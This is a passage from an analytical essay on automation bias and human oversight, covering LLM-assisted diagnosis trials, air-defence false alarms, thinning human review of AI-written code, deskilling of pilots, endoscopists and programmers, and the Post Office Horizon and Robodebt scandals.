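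Warnings are meant to make people suspicious only of the answers that deserve it. After their first trial, in which planted errors misled trained doctors, Qazi and colleagues ran another with 72 doctors, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three. To set their expectations, half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they saw an estimate of its accuracy and a green, amber or red light. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

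The doctors received both cues together, so the gain does not show which of them worked. The lights were probably more useful, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which of six answers is wrong. Three language models from different developers rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the light's colour. The trial therefore shows that doctors can make good use of a machine's warning about another machine, which is encouraging but not quite the same as doctors catching the errors themselves.

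An average over six cases can also rise even if doctors reject more of the sound recommendations. How much good advice they would reject because of the lights depends on how common errors are. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. With errors in half the cases, as in the trial, 100 recommendations produce 40 correct red lights and 5 false ones. If only 5 in 100 recommendations are wrong, they produce 4 correct red lights and 9 or 10 false ones. Doctors who trusted the lights as much as before would then reject more good advice than bad.

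### One minute in Kuwait, and a night near Moscow

These remedies help only if people have time to apply them. Wiener thought machines would act before people could correct them, and the clearest modern examples come from air defence.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at what they believed was a missile coming for them. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

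The crew had very little time, and the case seems to fit Wiener's argument closely. But the inquiry also found that their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It had also prepared the crews for a different kind of war. A US Defense Science Board task force later noted that the main phase of the fighting involved about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, and the crews needed to doubt alarms more than they had learned to.

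Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He doubted the alarm and told his superiors it was false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not think the system was ready, and that ground radar showed nothing.

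An example with invented numbers supports his reasoning. Suppose there was 1 chance in 10,000 of a real attack that night, and 1 chance in 100 that a real attack would begin with only five missiles. The chance of a real attack beginning with five missiles was then 1 in a million. If the chance of the satellites wrongly reporting five launches was 1 in 1,000, a false alarm was a thousand times as likely.

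Petrov had several advantages over the Patriot crew besides a few more minutes. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, he could compare the satellite data with a separate source of information, and his job was to report an attack, not to fire. The Patriot crew expected to die if they wrongly held fire. Judgement alone therefore doesn't explain why he and the crew acted differently.

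One success is also little evidence of how often such a check would work. Petrov is famous because he was right, and he later admitted he had been far from certain. Another officer might have passed the alarm on. If the missiles had been real, the same scepticism would have used up minutes his superiors needed.

The two cases support a narrower version of Wiener's argument. When an action is irreversible and time is short, giving someone a veto achieves little unless she also has, before the alarm sounds, a separate source of information and permission to hesitate.

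### Too much to read

A human check can also fail when no single decision is urgent, because the machine produces work faster than people can examine it. This is now happening in software development. Programmers normally submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the product.

In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. Compared with early 2025, each developer was producing about twice as many pull requests and the company 3.1 times as many, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

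The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
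|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they hadn't become lazy, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The middle row is hard to interpret because a silent approval may follow a careful reading. Still, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals doubled, as one would expect if they had run out of time.

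The company's measures of quality hardly moved. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though by one count it slipped from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is almost no evidence of whether the code was good, because reviewers who approved everything unread would produce an excellent one. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative. It fell slightly, but if the thinner review had missed many obvious faults, developers would have had to undo more of their work. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

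That is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers can undo only the faults they notice. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands causes trouble only when somebody has to change it. Each developer's reverts also increased by a factor of about 1.4, but the rate doesn't show this because their pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8.

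The revert rate stayed flat while people examined far less of the code, perhaps because human reviews had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. That explanation would be uncomfortable for people who believe in human review. Alternatively, the AI reviewers may have caught those faults, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer of them. The company's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

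It was also only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 332 busy code repositories and found that the rate of human review was 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap was not consistent when every contributor counted equally. When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers took 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

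This company could have used Wiener's remedy of slowing the machine down, which the Patriot crew could not. A pull request can wait until someone has read it, and developers can usually undo a bad one. But the company measured success by the number merged, so time spent waiting for review counted against the target. It would have been better to measure how well reviewers caught errors. Managers could plant known faults in a small sample of changes, see how many the reviewers find, and remove any they miss before release. A benefits agency could do the same with false flags, as long as no claimant's payment depended on the result.

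## Do users and institutions lose the ability to do without the machine?

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes only if she still knows enough about the work to recognise a bad result. Weizenbaum thought institutions lose this ability once they organise themselves around computers, but he had no measurements of skill. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave a more detailed account of how this loss might happen in industrial plants, arguing that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder.

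### What automation leaves to the operator

Control system designers may consider human operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so operators keep the remaining tasks. Usually they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skills she no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature quickly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets it swinging around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. If the temperature then behaves oddly, she can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she misjudged her last adjustment. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs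 more skill than usual.

The operator's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. When she has to step in, she may not have a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act within a minute can't do that.

Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

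Bainbridge thought the worst problem was that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this an impossible task. Her criticism is fair for a control room, where the computer decides too fast for anyone to follow, but less fair for a benefits office, where an officer may find it easy to check a transfer they would never have spotted without help.

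The problem gets worse as the machine improves. If a control system fails once a week, its operator takes over about a hundred times in two years. If engineers improve the system until it fails once in two years, the next operator may face her first real failure with no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training also has to cover general problem-solving. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control.

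### Pilots who could steer but lost track

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how much skill pilots keep. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still steer by hand, although only two of them ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots which way to steer. When they flew that way towards the airport, they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They made more errors when only part of the automation was on. After breaking off a landing, pilots who steered by hand missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when a computer controlled the engines, and two when they controlled the engines themselves.

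The pilots had more trouble with the mental side of flying. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. All but one could still tune a beacon, but they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the researchers had disabled the warnings without telling them. Pilots need these abilities to notice that the automation has gone wrong.

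Inattention may be part of the explanation. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how much their minds wandered when they used automation. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they pay attention to what the automation is doing.

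The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had worked without automation, so it can't show how much of the weakness automation caused. In an older study, pilots who did not fly for four months kept most of their physical skills but lost many of their mental ones, so mental skills seem to fade quickly whatever the reason for not practising. All 16 pilots in the experiment had also learned to fly and navigate without these systems, so it can't show how pilots who never acquired those skills would manage. Bainbridge had worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

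### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared roughly the three months before the system arrived with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, while doctors got used to it.

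| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points without AI is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

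The third row of the table suggests something else may have changed. In 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients and doctors in Poland had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen to about 36%. Instead it was slightly below the old rate, though that difference could be chance. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, so they couldn't rule out haste. They also had no comparison centres without AI, and the two centres with the highest rates fell furthest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly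 by luck.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that it was too early to blame AI alone. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the machine to mark something, in which case "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience probably didn't forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months. Consistent with this, an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though patients would be no better off in the meantime.

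A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one centre where half the rooms had AI. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study left out beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

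A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with tiny growths. Such distraction would be a harm of using AI rather than a loss of skill afterwards, but the result does show that the detection rate is an incomplete measure of a doctor's ability. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy without AI barely changed, from 0.062 before doctors started using AI to 0.063 after. The doctors may mostly have missed less advanced growths, though there were too few advanced ones to be sure.

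A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better results with the machine. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection among strong and weak doctors alike. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, as in the trials, and lowers it by 6.0 when it is off, as in Poland. A hospital that uses AI in a share *s* of its colonoscopies then gains overall when 8.1*s* > 6.0(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 43%.

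But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors who worked without AI in them may already have been used to having it. If those doctors had lost the full six points, AI would improve on the original rate by only 2.1 points, and the hospital would have to use it in more than 74% of colonoscopies to gain overall. On either assumption, the worst policy is to use AI just enough that doctors depend on it, but often make them work without it.

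### Programmers who finish the task without learning it

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required a programming library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

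The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because finding errors is the skill a programmer most needs when supervising an AI system.

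Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
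| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Still, the last group let the AI write the code and scored highest, which suggests that having a machine do the work doesn't have to prevent learning if people then make an effort to understand the result. The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, as many employers do, and this instruction discourages that effort.

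The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people remembered later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment that retested 55 students after 48 hours. Of those who had used AI, 41% couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Forgetting the exact code isn't serious in itself, but the students who had used AI also did worse on the retest as a whole.

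The earlier *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found, more encouragingly, that beginners who had trained with a code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one, both immediately after training and a week later. They may have kept up because their training also included changing code by hand after generating it, which is an easy precaution for employers to copy.

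### When the computers stop, and when nobody can judge

An institution can lose an ability through staff turnover, even if none of its staff forget anything. Suppose a benefits office has 50 officers who learned to assess claims before the software arrived, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. About 17 are left after ten years and about six after twenty. If their replacements have only ever worked from the software's flags, almost nobody in the office will then be able to assess a claim unaided.

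Dependence of judgement, in which people lose the ability to decide without a system, differs from operational dependence, in which work stops when the system fails. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Doctors who couldn't reach their records still had their medical knowledge, and they could work normally again once the computers were running. Some airport staff kept working during the outage by writing out boarding passes by hand.

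An outage shows within minutes that an office depends on software to operate, but the staff's inability to assess claims themselves can go unnoticed for years because the office looks normal while the software runs. If the software starts wrongly counting loans as income, it will keep running, and the staff may not notice the error.

There is little evidence that public bodies have reached this point. Auditors have mostly looked at old computer systems, not at the people who use them. In 2016, for example, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired staff to maintain programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. That supports Rosenberg's worry about programs that few people can alter, but it doesn't show whether officials can still assess a claim. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter,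 Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies to look for Bainbridge's ironies in three areas where technology plays a critical role, but case studies can show only that a problem exists somewhere, not how many offices have it.

An agency could test directly whether its staff have lost the ability to work without the software. It could give the same 200 old files to officers who learned the job before the software arrived and to officers who learned it afterward, hide the software's answers, and compare both groups' decisions with a careful review of each file. If the newer officers did much worse, the agency would have to check that inexperience wasn't the only reason. Until agencies run tests like this, Weizenbaum's argument about institutions remains plausible but largely unproven.

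### Systems that governments gave up

Governments have also withdrawn automated systems. The Netherlands used SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to combine records from different agencies and flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government did not appeal and stopped using it. Australia also gave up Robodebt, its automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments.

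The end of SyRI counts against Weizenbaum's claim that institutions can't abandon such systems, but SyRI was easy to give up. It had run in only a handful of projects, and Dutch offices could pay benefits and investigate fraud without it. Nobody had to do SyRI's work by hand afterwards, because the government stopped doing that work. An agency that gave up the program that calculates everyone's pension would have to replace it or find people who could do the calculations, and the end of SyRI is no evidence that it could do either.

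### Which skills are worth keeping

Most skills that machines have made unnecessary are no great loss. Few people can extract a square root by hand, for example, and this has not harmed engineering. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths may pay more attention to reaching hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the machine is missing or misleading.

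That is a better standard than preserving every old skill. Van de Sande and colleagues say the Polish study shows that reallocation is already happening, but it measured only a decline and doesn't show that the doctors had become better at anything else. Their practical proposals don't depend on that claim. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off.

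The skills worth protecting are the ones people need to detect a machine's failure or cope with it. A benefits officer who can't read a bank statement critically won't notice that the software is treating loans as wages. Her ability to add up the transfers in her head matters much less, because a second program can check the sum.

Detecting a failure takes far fewer people than replacing the machine. Suppose the office's 50 officers each handle 40 claims a day with the software, or 2,000 altogether, and that assessing a claim unaided takes 20 minutes. Checking a random sample of 1,000 claims a year would take 333 hours, less than a quarter of one officer's working year. If the software broke down completely, 50 skilled officers working eight hours a day could assess 1,200 claims, or 60% of the usual number. The agency would need 84 officers to keep up.

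A benefits office may not have to keep up with its normal workload when its automated system fails. It could repeat last month's payments for a week and correct the mistakes later, which takes hardly any skill. A pilot can't pause a flight, so airlines have a much stronger reason than benefits agencies to make sure everyone can manage without the machine.

The office still needs some people who can judge a claim, and they need regular practice. Officers could assess a few claims each week before seeing the software's answer, then compare the two and look into any disagreement. New recruits should do this most often, because they never had to learn the job without the software. Switching the software off to give officers practice could harm claimants if it is more accurate than the officers.

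## Why did public bodies defend wrong computer output?

An agency may refuse to listen to employees who can recognise a machine's mistakes. The British Post Office, the Australian welfare departments and the Dutch tax authority all defended wrong decisions about thousands of people for years after someone pointed out the error.

Officials may have defended wrong output because they believed the computer. Or they may have done it to save money, avoid embarrassment, or escape responsibility, as Wiener suspected of his "gadget worshipers". Such motives are hard to prove, but public inquiries can demand emails and memos that sometimes prove them. A document showing that an official knew about an error and then denied it is strong evidence that the official did not believe the computer. An official who avoided finding out is harder to judge, because someone who sincerely trusts a system also sees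 little point in paying for an investigation.

### Money that never went missing

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches in about September 1999. Subpostmasters ran most branches as independent businesses, and the Post Office held them liable under their contracts for losses.

Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the figure was £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £27,000, the Post Office treated her as £3,000 short. She could recount the cash but had no way to check Horizon's figure. The High Court's 2019 judgment on Horizon describes how that figure could be wrong. At Dalmellington in Scotland, the screen froze while a subpostmistress was recording a delivery of £8,000. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded four deliveries, which made her branch appear £24,000 short.

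The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim of the thefts was also the investigator and the prosecutor. The Post Office also suspended thousands of subpostmasters, many of whom it never prosecuted. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received a total of about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

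Investigators could have sincerely believed Horizon for some time, partly because the prosecutions seemed to confirm that it was right. Williams thinks it very likely that many of the accused faced charges of both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have told them that theft probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably did not. Innocent people therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty, and others paid for shortfalls to keep their branches. Investigators who already trusted Horizon could take every guilty plea and payment as an admission. But courts did not convict 50 to 60 of the accused, which should have made the investigators less confident.

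He could also have been misled by the system's general accuracy. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 sets of accounts a year, and the software gets 99.99% of the 120,000 right. If the other 12 all show false shortfalls, and dishonest staff cause 24 real ones, one shortfall in three will be false. Someone could honestly think that such an accurate system must be right about a particular shortfall, but that mistake could send someone to prison.

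### What the Post Office knew

Some Fujitsu employees found out before the roll-out that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. Williams is more careful about the Post Office, where he is satisfied that a number of employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the version in use until 2010 could make such errors. Some of them may therefore not have known, and may have believed Horizon's figures. He does not allow for this with the version that replaced it in 2010, writing that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew that it, too, showed false gains and losses.

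Williams has not yet published his reasons for these findings. The first volume, which contains them, is mainly about the victims' suffering and compensation. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes would come out together and were still some months away. In mid-November, the website of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed only the first. The findings also do not establish that the people who decided to prosecute knew about the bugs, since in a large organisation a technician may know about a fault that a prosecutor has never heard of.

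In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office presented its failure mostly as closed-minded credulity. It said its executives had assumed that subpostmasters were to blame and refused to consider that Horizon might be at fault, even after independent investigators from the firm Second Sight criticised the system in 2013. Paula Vennells, who was chief executive at the time of that criticism, told the inquiry she had been "too trusting" and had "no sense there was any conspiracy at all", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Both the Post Office and Vennells had an interest in appearing naive rather than dishonest.

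The Clarke Advice is the document hardest to reconcile with the idea that the Post Office was naive. In it, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office in July 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had known about bugs and had not told the courts. Neither the advice nor its substance reached the board. The Post Office says its lawyers failed to appreciate how important the advice was, and that nobody deliberately kept it from the board. The journalist's commentary in Post Office Scandal's *Closing statements* calls this "a moot point".

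The Post Office stopped bringing these prosecutions in the autumn of 2013 but defended Horizon for another six years. It dismissed Second Sight in 2015 and spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2019, the High Court judge compared its position to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The decision to stop prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence suggests that the Post Office no longer fully trusted the system. It might still have believed in Horizon and only lacked an expert witness whom courts would accept, but an organisation in that position would normally want to find out why its witness had kept quiet about bugs. For anyone who understood the Clarke Advice and helped to defend Horizon afterwards, convenience is a better explanation than trust.

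The police may eventually find out more about individuals. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that detectives had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution and expected to finish preparing their files for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028.

### The legal presumption that computers work

Courts also accepted Horizon's figures, and English law encouraged them to. Until 2000, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document to prove a fact had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

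In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69, having concluded that it "serves no useful purpose", according to Law Gazette. One worry was that prosecutions might fail merely because the evidence did not meet a technical requirement. The Post Office supported the change and, in Law Gazette's words, "got its way". The Commission recommended repeal two years before Horizon reached the branches, so the Post Office's support is evidence that it wanted easier prosecutions, not that it wanted to hide the system's bugs.

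The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule that replaced section 69. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. If the defence shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

A subpostmaster trying to rebut the presumption that the computer was working could check only her own screen and cash. The records that could have revealed a bug belonged to Fujitsu or to the Post Office, which was prosecuting her. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the presumption unreasonably difficult to rebut, and cites the trial of the subpostmistress Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010. Jo Hamilton, another subpostmistress, whose conviction the courts later overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should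 have to prove the computer was working.

The presumption is also convenient for courts. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby points out in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up litigation and helps courts avoid a technical examination of the system. A judge can apply it without believing that the computer was right.

Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. Courts had not interpreted it very strictly. In the shoplifting case *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the shop's tills. A Post Office manager who knew nothing about the bugs could have vouched for Horizon just as sincerely. The Ministry of Justice blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. But it accepts that a change could help defendants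 challenge computer evidence. If a prosecutor has to call a witness to say the system works, the defence can at least ask that witness which faults she knows about and how she would have heard of others.

The government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti put forward an amendment to reinstate section 69 in February 2026. She wanted prosecutors to provide "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of the hardware and software they relied on. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", which commits the government to very little.

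Restoring the old section unchanged would be a problem because it could now apply to every text message in a criminal case. The ministry wants any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device records, such as a photograph. It also wants to exclude breathalyser readings, which is odd because the device calculates the result and a driver can lose her licence because of it. However, courts handle so many driving cases that a new requirement could be expensive.

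Probable Futures, an academic research project, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because police and prosecutors now use systems whose outputs are only probable. Suppose a face-matching program is right about nine suspects in ten. It could pick out the wrong person while working exactly as its makers intended. Proof that it was working properly would not help that person, who would need to know how often the program is wrong in similar cases.

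### Robodebt and the invented income

Australia's Robodebt scheme could produce a false debt even when the computer worked as officials intended. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures appeared to conflict and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

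Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the next 13. She correctly reports that she has no income while on benefit. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

| | In each of the 13 fortnights at work | In each of the 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
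| What averaging says she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The annual total is right, but averaging has moved half of her wages into the period when she had none. Averaging also lowers her income in the fortnights she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefit then. Under a simplified income test in which benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 each fortnight. Although she told the truth, she would have a debt of A$5,850 after 13 fortnights.

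Anyone could find Robodebt's mistake with simple arithmetic. Averaging gives the right fortnightly figure only for people whose income hardly varies, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed. Excessive trust in a computer is therefore an odd explanation for the scheme. But officials might still have sincerely believed that the law allowed them to use averages as evidence, especially as some had done so before the scheme began.

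The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found documents that make even this belief hard to accept. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that calculating debts from averaged income was inconsistent with the legislation. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 said the proposal would need a change in the law, but the version of the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why the advice had changed. He rejects that finding.

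Officials later missed several chances to settle the question. From 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled that averages did not prove a debt. These rulings were private and each applied to only one person. An appeal could have led to a public decision affecting everyone, but the department did not appeal. In 2018, an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left the advice as a draft. The government stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

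None of these events proves that a particular official knew the scheme was illegal. But an official confident that it was legal would have had good reason to appeal, or to ask the firm to finish its advice. Leaving the question open made sense mainly for people who expected an unwelcome answer. The scheme's promised savings of more than A$1 billion also gave them a motive to leave it open.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement for Robodebt's victims in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. But he saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he cited the saying that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy. His view was reasonable on the evidence he had, but the Commission later obtained internal documents and questioned the officials who wrote them, which changed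 how the scandal looked. The victims challenged the settlement in light of the new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. An early finding of mere incompetence may therefore reflect limited access to documents, which is a good reason to wait for the rest of Williams's report.

### How claimants came to carry the burden of proof

The law required the Australian government to establish that a person owed a debt before recovering it. Previously, officers who found a discrepancy could ask an employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, people who received a letter had to find payslips or bank statements themselves, often from several years earlier, and enter the figures online. By late 2016 the department was starting about as many reviews in a week as it had previously carried out in a year. It could not have done this if its staff still had to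 establish what each person had earned.

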